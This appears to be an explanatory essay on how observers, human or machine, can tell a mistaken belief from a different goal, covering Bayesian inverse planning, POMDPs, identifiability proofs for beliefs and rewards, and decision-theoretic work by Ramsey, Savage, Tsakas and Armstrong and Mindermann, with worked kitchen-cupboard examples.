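# Telling a Mistaken Belief from a Different Goal: What an Observer Can Learn from a Person's Actions

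## How a mistaken belief and a different goal lead to the same action

People explain one another's behaviour by what they want and what they believe. A man who walks to the library on a Sunday presumably wants a book and thinks the library is open. Psychologists call the ability to reason in this way theory of mind, and since the mid-2000s cognitive scientists have modelled it as statistical inference, in which an observer sees a person's actions and infers the wants and beliefs behind them. Because wants and beliefs jointly produce actions, someone with an ordinary goal and a mistaken belief can behave the same way as someone with an unusual goal whose beliefs are correct.

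Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, call the man Harold and offer several explanations for why he is standing at a locked door. He may want a book and falsely believe that the library opens on Sundays. He may be almost sure it is shut, but need the book so badly that a slim chance is worth the walk. Or he may know it is shut and have come to put a book in the night drop box. Other evidence can make one explanation more likely (if he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he is more likely to be going to the drop box), but his walk across campus is the same in all three cases. Baker and colleagues call the inference "ill-posed" because the observations alone do not settle the answer.

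### Beliefs, goals and Bayes' rule

Bayesian inverse planning turns this everyday reasoning into a calculation. A belief is a set of probabilities that the person assigns to ways the world might be, including what their own actions will lead to. A person has a false belief when they assign high probability to something untrue. Someone with no idea which cupboard holds the tea is ignorant rather than mistaken, and assigns the same probability to each cupboard. A goal is what the person wants, and its utility, or reward, is a number that measures how much they want it.

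People slip and get distracted, so the models do not assume that a person always takes the best action. Most use softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The value is what the person expects to gain by their own standards, minus the effort, and β sets how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. With two actions worth 1 and 0, a person with β of about 2.94 takes the better one 95% of the time.

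An action's expected value depends on belief multiplied by utility. Suppose someone wants tea with utility u and gives probability p to its being in the left cupboard rather than the right. The left cupboard is then worth u × p to them and the right one u × (1 − p), a difference of u × (2p − 1). For a person with utility 1 who is certain the tea is in the left cupboard, the difference is 1. It is also 1 for a person who wants tea twice as much but is only 75% sure, so the two will open the left cupboard equally often. When two different pairs of belief and goal predict the same behaviour, the belief and the goal (or desire) are confounded.

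The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each combination of belief b and goal g before seeing anything. On seeing an action a, the observer moves to a posterior by Bayes' rule:

P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(b, g)

For each combination of belief and goal, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that belief and goal would have acted as the person did. The observer then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The inference is joint because the observer scores each belief and goal as a pair, rather than settling the goal first and then fitting a belief to it.

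When comparing only two explanations, it is easier to work in odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is under one explanation than under the other. A ratio of 19 turns even odds into 19 to 1. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the observation doesn't help to distinguish the explanations.

### A person who sees only part of the world

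Calculating the likelihood P(a | b, g) requires a theory of how people act on their beliefs. The standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which comes from operations research and robotics. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot in an office building where corridors can look like corners and movements sometimes go wrong. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. It also lists the observations the agent might receive and how probable each is. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken.) The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a probability for every state, revises these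 after each observation, and chooses actions based on them.

Their smallest example has four squares in a row. The robot can recognise the third, which is its goal, but the other three look identical. It starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of those three. Then it tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. It now assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first square, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. After it tries again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot now believes it is probably in the fourth square, but one time in ten it will actually be in the first. Its belief will then be mistaken even though its reasoning was faultless. People can be wrong in the same way, so a mistaken belief in these models does not mean that a person is irrational.

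Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Stopping to ask for directions does both, since it takes time and provides information. An observer who forgets this will misread someone who opens a cupboard only to see what is in it.

Inverse planning runs such a model backwards. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, spell out the chain for a single action. With b₀ for the person's starting belief, o for what they perceive, b₁ for the revised belief and s for the situation, it is:

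P(b₀, b₁, g, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, g, s)

The factors, from right to left, are the observer's prior, what a person in that situation would perceive, how that perception would change their belief, and what they would then do, given their goal. The observer often already knows some of these quantities, most commonly the situation, and each known quantity leaves fewer combinations to consider.

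### Tea on the left, coffee on the right

An observer knows that a kitchen has two cupboards, with tea in the left one and coffee in the right. Someone comes in for a drink, and the observer considers tea and coffee equally likely. The observer also gives probability 0.9 that the person knows the layout and 0.1 that they have it swapped, and assumes that the choice of drink is independent of this belief, so the priors multiply. The person opens the cupboard where they think their drink is with probability 0.95, and otherwise opens the other one by a slip. The observer sees the person open the left cupboard.

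| The person wants | Belief about the layout | Prior | Chance of going left | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | knows it | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 0.855 |
| coffee | has it swapped | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |
| coffee | knows it | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| tea | has it swapped | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. After seeing the trip, the observer raises the probability that the goal is tea from 0.5 to 0.86. They learn nothing about the belief taken by itself, because the probability that the person knows the layout was 0.9 before the trip and is 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9 after it.

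The tea drinker who knows the layout and the coffee drinker who believes it is swapped each go left with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. The posterior favours the informed tea drinker by 0.855 to 0.095, or 9 to 1. The prior odds were also 9 to 1 (0.45 to 0.05), so the observer's preference between these two explanations comes entirely from what they assumed before the person walked in.

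Seeing the same action repeated does not help an observer tell a mistaken belief from a different goal. Suppose the person goes left a thousand times, wanting the same drink each time, and is always stopped before anyone, including the person, sees what is in the cupboard. Each trip favors the explanations that don't need a slip by 19 to 1, so after two trips the ones that do need a slip share less than 0.003 of the probability. The posterior then settles at 0.9 for the informed tea drinker and 0.1 for the mistaken coffee drinker. Further trips leave these 9 to 1 odds unchanged because both explanations make each trip equally likely, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

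A different observer, who has watched this person drink coffee for years, might start with a probability of 0.9 that the person wants coffee. The prior for an informed tea drinker is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the prior for a mistaken coffee drinker is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For this observer the odds are even and stay even however many trips the person makes, so the two observers will never come to agree by watching.

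The probabilities would change if the observer learned one of the two unknowns from another source. If the original observer learns for certain that the person wants coffee, only the coffee rows of the table remain, and the probability that the person has the cupboards swapped rises from 0.1 to 0.095 / 0.14, about 0.68. The step to the left is now evidence about belief. If the observer learns instead that the person stocked the cupboards this morning and knows the layout, the step becomes evidence about the goal, and the probability of tea rises to 0.95. This is what Baker and colleagues mean by joint inference, in which conclusions about beliefs inform conclusions about desires and vice versa. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the same point with a triad of beliefs, desires and actions.

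That 2025 paper notes that researchers who study AI systems are often unsure of both a system's goals and its beliefs, which makes attribution "very underdetermined".

### Why the difference matters to a helper

Someone who only wants to predict the next trip can ignore the problem, since the person goes to the left cupboard under both leading explanations. A helper has to tell the two apart, because each person wants something different. A coffee drinker who has mixed up the cupboards would probably like to hear that the coffee is on the right, while a tea drinker would like the kettle on and has no use for a remark about coffee. By the figures in the table, a helper who calls out a correction every time someone goes left will be correcting a mistaken coffee drinker about one time in ten.

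*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated household robots on two kinds of help, correcting a false belief and completing a goal that the person has not stated. In one scene, a man named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent as long as the mistake does not get in his way. Once the mistake stops him from finding the apple, the robot should fetch the apple from the refrigerator. By this standard, a helper needs to know the person's goal to decide whether a false belief is worth mentioning.

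Software assistants face this problem when they interpret users' requests. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who sees a ModuleNotFoundError, the message Python gives when it cannot find a package, and asks the assistant to reinstall the package, believing it is missing. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it does not fix the error. In a set of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of user instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and found that the assistants noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Not all of these faulty instructions reflect false beliefs, since some merely leave something out, and the causes include users' preferences as well as their limited view of the problem. A programmer who wants a clean reinstall for other reasons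 would type much the same request, and an assistant that overruled it would make the opposite error.

### From goals alone to beliefs and goals together

The earliest models in this line inferred only goals. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) proposed that observers understand actions by "inverse planning", much as vision scientists describe sight as computer graphics in reverse. Sixteen people watched animations of a mouse running through a box to a piece of cheese. The mouse's first path fitted both a simple goal (get the cheese) and a more complicated one (get the cheese by way of a certain spot). As further paths from new starting points bent through the same spot, people grew steadily more confident of the complicated goal, as Bayes' rule predicts. The paper acknowledges that many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any stretch of behaviour,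 but avoids this problem by assuming that the mouse and the observer both know the layout of the box.

In the kitchen example, that assumption rules out both rows in which the person has the cupboards mixed up. The remaining rows give tea a probability of 0.95 after one trip and nearly 1 after a thousand. If the person actually wants coffee but has the cupboards mixed up, more trips make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

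In *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006) used a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts her toy in a basket and goes out, someone moves the toy to a box, and Sally comes back and looks in the basket. They compared two models of a child watching this. In the simpler model, beliefs always match the world, so the child must conclude that Sally wanted something other than the toy, such as the basket. In the richer model, beliefs depend on what a person has seen, so the child can conclude that Sally is mistaken about where the toy is.

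They then told such stories to three- and four-year-olds and kept the answers of 45. Children who had expected Sally to go to the toy's true location more often explained her behaviour by what she wanted ("well, that's where she wants to look"). Those who had expected her to go to the basket more often cited what she believed or had been able to see. Few children in either group invented an outright alternative goal or source of information, so there is little evidence on that point.

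The richer model still needed a prior. If Sally goes straight to the box even though she never saw the toy moved, she may want something else, or somebody may have told her it was there. Goodman and colleagues set the priors so that a change of belief was the more likely explanation, because the story stresses how much Sally wants her toy.

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) returned to inferring goals alone. They said their models assume that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs always match the facts. The method did well within this limit. In one experiment, a model that allowed for intermediate stops on the way to a goal correlated at 0.97 with people's predictions of where an agent would go next. But the mazes gave people little reason to suspect a false belief, so the result is little evidence of whether the method could detect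 one. The paper named POMDPs as the way to infer beliefs as well, but left them out partly because they require so much computation.

Baker and colleagues took that step in the 2011 paper that introduced Harold. They described their work as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to explain how people jointly infer beliefs and desires by inverting a POMDP, and they tested it on animations of a student looking for a food truck. Their 2017 model added inferences about what the person had perceived.

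Later work keeps the scheme but computes it differently. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) limits the possible beliefs to a finite list by dividing probability into a fixed number of equal portions and distributing them among the states in every possible way. It then scores every combination of goal, starting belief and starting state. Three portions and four states already give 20 beliefs to combine with every goal. *AutoToM* (2025) gets its likelihoods by asking a language model whether an action is likely given a stated goal and belief. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) still defines the method as inverting a POMDP.

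*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a neural model with separate slots for belief and desire. Removing the desire slot made the model much worse at predicting where an agent was heading. Removing the belief slot hardly changed its predictions, because the agents believed at most five of the 24 possible destinations were closed, and their beliefs seldom affected where they went. However, without the belief slot, the model could not be used to predict what an agent would do if it believed a particular place was closed.

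## What can be proved about separating beliefs from goals

In the kitchen example, which had only two drinks and two possible layouts, a thousand trips to the left cupboard did not change the odds between an informed tea drinker and a mistaken coffee drinker. A longer record with more places and choices would not settle the matter either if the observer assumes the person could want anything at all, because for every belief about what actions lead to, there is a goal that predicts exactly the same behaviour.

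### A matching goal for every belief

Suppose a person moves between a number of states and chooses an action in each. They always know which state they are in, but may be wrong about where an action will take them. (Someone who has the cupboards swapped is wrong in this way, since they think that opening the left one will leave them holding coffee.) Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability they give to ending up in state s′. The value of the action, Q(s, a), is its reward now plus what the person expects to follow:

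Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states. V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ before choosing an action there, and the discount γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The value V of a state depends only on the values Q of the actions available there. For a softmax chooser, V is (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q), which is close to the value of the best action when β is large.

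Under softmax choice, the log of the odds of taking action a rather than action b is β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)). However long observers watch, then, they can learn only differences in Q. Now give the person any other belief, p*, together with this reward:

r*(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ p*(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The formula subtracts exactly the amount that the new person expects to follow, so adding it back gives Q(s, a) again. Every action has the same value as before, and the person takes it just as often. The proof holds for any p*.

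In the kitchen example, suppose a person values holding tea at 1 and holding coffee at 0, gets no reward for the trip itself, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If they know the layout, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0. If they believe the cupboards are swapped, the formula gives a reward of 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for going left and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for going right. This person still prefers tea and thinks it is on the right, but likes opening the left cupboard and dislikes opening the right one by just enough to cancel the mistake. This goal is contrived, though some of the children in the Sally study offered something close to it.

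The same formula also gives the mistaken coffee drinker, with one extra step. Behaviour determines only the differences between values within a state, so the observer can add any constant to all the values in that state without changing what the person does there. Someone already holding a drink can only drink it, so the observer can't learn from this how much they like it, and is free to make tea worth 0 and coffee worth 1. With the swapped belief, the rewards for going left and right are then both 0, and the result describes a person who wants coffee and is wrong about where it is.

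*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer what people want from what they do. Both run into this problem. One of the rewards that fit any behaviour perfectly sets the reward for each action to the log of how often the person takes it, which amounts to wanting to act as one already does. With β at 1, someone who goes left 95% of the time gets −0.05 for going left and −3.00 for going right. Under this reward every state is worth zero, so the person has no reason to care where an action leads, and the same goal fits every belief they could hold.

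The proof does not work if the observer fixes the goal and varies the belief, because only the second term of Q can then change, and it can shift the advantage of one action over another by at most γ times the gap between the best and worst states. Suppose a trip can bring at most a cup of tea worth 1, and opening the left cupboard has a reward of −5 while opening the right one has a reward of 0. No belief about the cupboards makes the left one the better choice, so someone who keeps opening it must want something besides tea or is not choosing by value. Behaviour can therefore rule out goals, but it cannot rule out any belief about consequences unless the observer assumes some limit on what people want.

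Even a mild limit on people's possible goals can give an observer evidence against some beliefs. Suppose people care about drinks and not about which way they walk, and that the two cupboards are equally far away. Then a person who thinks that both cupboards hold tea has no reason to prefer the left, so repeated trips to the left are strong evidence against that belief. The person may still believe that the cupboards are swapped, because wanting coffee is an ordinary goal that would explain the same trips.

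### Counting the unknowns

With three states and two actions in each, the observer learns 3 numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The probability of the second action follows from the first. The observer has to find 18 numbers from these 3, even if they already know β and the discount. Six are rewards, one for each action in each state. The other 12 describe the person's beliefs about which state comes next, with two probabilities for each action in each state because the third is whatever remains.

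| What the observer already knows | Unknowns left | Numbers from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| neither rewards nor beliefs | 18 | 3 |
| all the beliefs | 6 | 3 |
| all the beliefs, and the reward for one action in each state | 3 | 3 |
| all the rewards | 12 | 3 |

Rawat and Rust give a general formula for the number of unknowns, which comes to 22 in this case, made up of the discount, 3 rewards and 18 transition probabilities. They count 3 rewards instead of 6 because they treat one action in each state as the zero point, and they include transition probabilities that follow from the rest. They write that there will generally be "more equations than unknowns", but by their own count there are more unknowns than equations, which leaves the person's beliefs and rewards undetermined.

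To recover the rewards, an observer who knows every belief still needs what economists call an anchor, an action in each state whose reward is already known. A study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), which Rawat and Rust describe, uses quitting as the anchor by assuming that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. There are then as many known numbers as unknowns, so the observer can calculate the rewards exactly. But if quitting is a relief or a disappointment, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model still fits the readers' behaviour perfectly.

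The bottom row of the table is worse, because an observer who knows exactly what the person wants still has 12 unknown beliefs and only 3 numbers to work them out from. In the kitchen example, learning that the person wanted coffee was informative because only one question about their beliefs was open from the start, which was whether they had the layout the right way round.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct, or that the goal is known

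Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what their actions lead to match the actual probabilities. The analyst works out from the records how often each action leads to each result, and assumes that the person believes the same figures. This determines all 12 beliefs, but it also rules out false belief as an explanation, much as the early inverse-planning models did when they assumed that the mouse knew its box.

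The matching-goal formula shows where the error goes if the assumption is wrong. One reward that will fit the behaviour of a mistaken person is

r(s, a) + γ × (what the person expects to follow − what they would expect if they knew the facts)

so the analyst records whatever the person got wrong as something they want. Someone who badly overrates their chance of winning a lottery comes out as a person who enjoys buying tickets. Checking the fit will not expose the mistake, since the fit is perfect. The two accounts come apart only when something changes. Tell the gambler the true odds and they may stop, whereas a person who likes buying tickets will carry on. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards which predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once actions lead somewhere else. (There are theorems on when several environments are enough to recover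 the rewards, though these have conditions of their own.)

The other way around the problem is to assume that the goal is known. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which examines how professional tennis servers think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. Servers choose where to aim at each score, and the study sets their reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. As the table would suggest, fixing the reward was not enough, and the analysis also had to restrict the form that the servers' beliefs could take.

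Few people have goals as clear as a tennis professional's, and even here the assumption could mislead an observer. If a player avoids wide serves because they hurt a sore shoulder, the observer would conclude that the player believes wide serves lose points. This is the reverse of the lottery error, because the observer mistakes an unrecorded want for a false belief.

### Ramsey, Savage and the price of a bet

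An observer who can offer the person carefully designed choices might learn more than one who only watches. Philosophers and economists have long held that well-chosen bets can reveal both how likely someone thinks an event is and how much they want each prize. The philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the first such method in 1926. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs it in four steps.

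Ramsey begins by looking for an event whose outcome the person doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Suppose one bet gives them a week in Rome if the coin lands heads and a week at home if it lands tails, and a second bet swaps the prizes. If they prefer Rome to home but are indifferent between the bets, they must think heads and tails equally likely. An observer can then use the coin to compare differences in value. If Rome is set at 1 and home at 0, any prize the person likes exactly as much as a coin toss between the two is worth 0.5. Further tosses between prizes already on the scale can divide it as finely as the observer likes.

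The last step turns the scale on beliefs. Suppose that a weekend at the coast has come out at 0.7, and that Harold, the man at the library door, is indifferent between that weekend and a bet that gives him Rome if the library is open and home if it is shut. With X for the better prize, Y for the worse one and Z for the sure thing, his degree of belief is

(value of Z − value of Y) / (value of X − value of Y) = (0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7

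The statistician Leonard Savage built a fuller theory in 1954. He started from a person's preferences among acts. An act is a list of what the person would get in each possible state of the world. If those preferences obey his axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits those preferences, provided that each prize is worth the same in every state.

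That proviso is where the trouble lies. Jacques Drèze raised it in 1961, and Edi Karni and then Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane were among those who pursued it in later decades. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains it with a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness from which he may recover within the year. An insurance policy costs her $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. She is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. If he recovers she will be $10,000 worse off for having bought it, and if he does not she will be $90,000 better off, so her indifference means that

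probability of recovery × worth of a dollar if he recovers = 9 × probability of no recovery × worth of a dollar if he does not

If money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. But money may well be more useful to her if he recovers. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her then, the same choice implies a probability of 0.75, and if nine times as much, 0.5. Her choices determine only the product of probability and value, and further bets on his recovery will determine the same product. Paying her for an accurate forecast does not solve this problem either. Under a standard payment rule, if she thinks the chances are even and money is worth three times as much to her after a recovery, she does best by reporting 0.75.

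Tsakas's general argument closely resembles the matching-goal proof, with multiplication in place of subtraction. For any other set of probabilities that gives each state some chance, we can multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. Probability times utility then stays the same in every state, so her choices stay the same too. An observer can therefore predict what insurance she will buy without knowing which probabilities are hers, but they matter a good deal for predicting whether she will book a holiday for the two of them next summer.

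In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called the problem serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." Ramsey's method is less vulnerable to it in theory, because he allowed the prizes to be complete descriptions of how things turn out, including the husband's health. But to measure how much the woman values such prizes, Ramsey would have to ask her how she would choose if a coin toss decided whether her husband recovers, which is a choice she can imagine but nobody can offer her.

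Many of the later remedies also rely on hypothetical choices. Karni and colleagues asked for preferences under probabilities that the analyst supplies, and Schervish and colleagues asked for comparisons between a lottery in one state and a lottery in another. Drèze instead looked at cases where people can influence what happens, but this doesn't help when the belief concerns something already settled, such as which cupboard holds the tea. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

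Tsakas's remedy uses only choices. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he had an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo but not which one he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which one he got. The observer can therefore offer her two bets that he got the drug, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he does not. Within each bet, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so money is worth the same to her either way and its value does not affect how she bets.

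Say she puts the chance that he had the drug at 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. The overall chance that he had the drug must be 0.5, so she must put the chance of recovery at 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. She therefore puts the chance that he had the placebo and recovered at 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The chance of the placebo was 0.5, so she puts his chance of recovering without the drug at 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

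The arithmetic is sound, but it needs three assumptions that her choices cannot test: that she is indifferent to the treatment once she knows the outcome, that she accepts the stated odds of the trial, and that the placebo does not change her view of his chances. Tsakas defends these as common sense and compares them to the assumptions behind instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers accept one untestable claim because it is easier to believe than another. The comparison seems fair, since the method replaces a doubtful assumption about how she values money with more plausible ones about a drug trial.

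How well choices can separate beliefs from goals also depends on the rule people use to turn them into decisions. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices can identify both beliefs and utilities for many people who do not maximise expected utility because they treat unknown odds differently from known ones. The observer would first have to know that the person decides in this way.

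### When any goal can lead to any action

Everything so far assumes that people pursue what they want, given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a way of behaving. False beliefs are part of the planner, as are forgetfulness, bias and any other failing that keeps a person from getting what they want.

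Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the behaviour in question. This removes the asymmetry found earlier. Someone who wanted only tea and chose by value would not pay 5 to open a cupboard for a cup of tea worth 1, but someone who wanted only tea could do so if they chose by some other rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any behaviour, which they call degenerate. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do, gets a reward of 1 each time they do it, and plans perfectly. The third reverses this, so that the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. A fourth explanation is harder to dismiss as a trick. It starts with whatever explanation seems most sensible,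 reverses the sign of every reward, and assumes the person pursues the opposite of what those rewards favour. The two reversals cancel, so a person with exactly opposite goals behaves in exactly the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are among the shortest possible because they consist of that program and a line or two more. Reversing the goals adds only a pair of minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot separate a set of goals from its opposite.

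This argument has two weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The results therefore hold only for languages that are reasonable in a sense the paper defines loosely. Second, the claim that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a true account of someone's failings must include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. The result about reversed goals does not depend on this conjecture.

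Observing the person in more environments does not help either, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows how the person would act in every situation. Whatever a helper with the same knowledge does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible under some goal it cannot rule out.

One of their examples of belief-desire confounding is an ordinary poker game. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who holds the better hand.

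Most people would try to find out by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but note that it relies on assumptions people make about one another without noticing. If Alice might be someone who pursues the opposite of what she wants whenever she can see her opponent's hand, watching her play with Bob's cards face up doesn't prove what she wants.

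### What inverse planning assumes, and why

Inverse planning makes those assumptions explicit. It considers only a small family of rules that could connect goals to actions and a list of possible goals, with a prior over each. In the softmax model, for instance, reversing the goal leaves behaviour unchanged only if β also changes sign. The models require β to be positive, which rules out this alternative, and other assumptions rule out others.

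| Rival explanation | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|
| wants nothing and follows a routine | what people do depends on what they want |
| wants to do exactly what they do | people mostly want outcomes, such as a drink |
| hates everything they do and picks the worst option | people tend to choose what they value more |
| has the opposite goals and pursues them backwards | people tend to choose what they value more |
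| wants coffee and has the cupboards swapped | none of these |

The models can relax these restrictions without giving them up. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lets the person plan only a few steps ahead, so bad planning becomes a third possible explanation alongside false belief and unusual goals. But the person still searches for a way to reach one of a fixed set of goals. Inverse planning also restricts how beliefs form, which matters for the last row of the table. It assumes that people perceive what is in front of them and revise their beliefs accordingly, so it can't attribute swapped beliefs about the cupboards to someone who has just looked into both.

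This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, who would accept most of it. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no amount of observation will supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let the observer infer the rest. This leaves open what justifies the assumptions that inverse planning makes.

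Success at predicting what people do can't show which explanation is right, since the rival explanations predict the same things. Bradley explains that Ramsey did not try to derive from behaviour the theory that people do what they think is best. Ramsey admitted that the theory did not fit all the facts, but he assumed it because nobody can measure anything without some theory of what they are measuring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* instead appeals to inference to the best explanation to justify treating the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem as a person's real beliefs and desires. This is reasonable, but "best" then has to mean more than "simplest", or the degenerate explanations are not ruled out.

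The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis tried to say what more is involved, and both called their answer the principle of charity. Davidson asked how one could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. He argued that an interpreter must start by taking the speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent, because we would have no reason to credit a creature with beliefs if we could not read its behaviour that way. Lewis asked how all the facts about a person's body and behaviour could determine what the person believes and wants. He required that the beliefs and desires make sense of the behaviour and be reasonable to have, given the person's life and evidence. He later pointed out that the first requirement is too weak by itself, because any set of beliefs and desires that fits the behaviour can be scrambled into a perverse set that fits equally well.

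On this view, charity is part of what it means to have beliefs and wants. Saying that a person hated everything they did and always chose the worst would be more a misuse of the words "belief" and "want" than a strange discovery about human nature. This is a good reply to the degenerate explanations and the reversed goals, but it less clearly justifies the particular restrictions in a working model, such as a softmax rule with a certain β. Observers also differ in how they apply charity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice in a well-known gambling puzzle was rational.

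People also have a more everyday reason to trust the assumptions, at least when they watch other people. In their own case, they know the belief and the goal as well as the action. Ramsey doubted that people can tell by introspection how strongly they believe something, but they can usually tell which cupboard they thought the coffee was in. To apply this knowledge to someone else, an observer has to assume that other people work in much the same way, which is itself a form of charity.

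When an observer must choose between two ordinary explanations, the choice depends on which version of the principle of charity they adopt. A crude version is to interpret a person so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. This always favours an unusual goal over a false belief, so the observer would conclude that Sally wanted the basket. Davidson did not intend this, and left room for errors that the interpreter can explain. Lewis's version deals with the case more directly, because the observer asks what someone with Sally's evidence ought to believe. She was out of the room when the toy was moved, so it is reasonable for her to believe, falsely, that it is still where she left it.

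## What the person could see

If Sally is out of the room when someone moves her toy, an observer can tell that she missed the move without knowing what she wants or seeing where she looks. Being in a position to perceive a fact is called perceptual access, and line of sight is its visual form. Perceptual access helps an observer tell a mistaken belief from a different goal because the observer can infer part of what a person probably believes from what they saw or missed, without relying on how they act. Anything in the action that the belief doesn't explain is then evidence about the goal.

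### Glass doors and solid doors

In the kitchen example, the observer gave a probability of 0.1 that the person had the tea and coffee swapped. Suppose the cupboards have glass doors. Anyone who walks in can see the tea on the left and the coffee on the right, so most people who had them swapped will notice their mistake. If one in ten overlooks what is behind the glass, the chance of a swapped belief falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When the person goes left, the probability that they want tea is now

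0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.94

compared with 0.86 when the doors were solid. The trip itself still does nothing to separate an informed tea drinker from a mistaken coffee drinker. The odds between them have risen from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1 only because the glass makes the mistake less likely in the first place.

With solid doors, the observer can learn more by waiting to see what the person does after opening a cupboard. Once the person opens the left cupboard and sees tea, they know where it is, whatever they believed before. They then either take it (with probability 0.95 if they want tea and 0.05 if they don't) or close the door and go to the right cupboard.

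| The person wants | Belief on the way in | Probability after going left | Chance of closing the door | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | knew the layout | 0.855 | 0.05 | 0.0428 | 0.243 |
| coffee | had it swapped | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.0903 | 0.513 |
| coffee | knew the layout | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.0428 | 0.243 |
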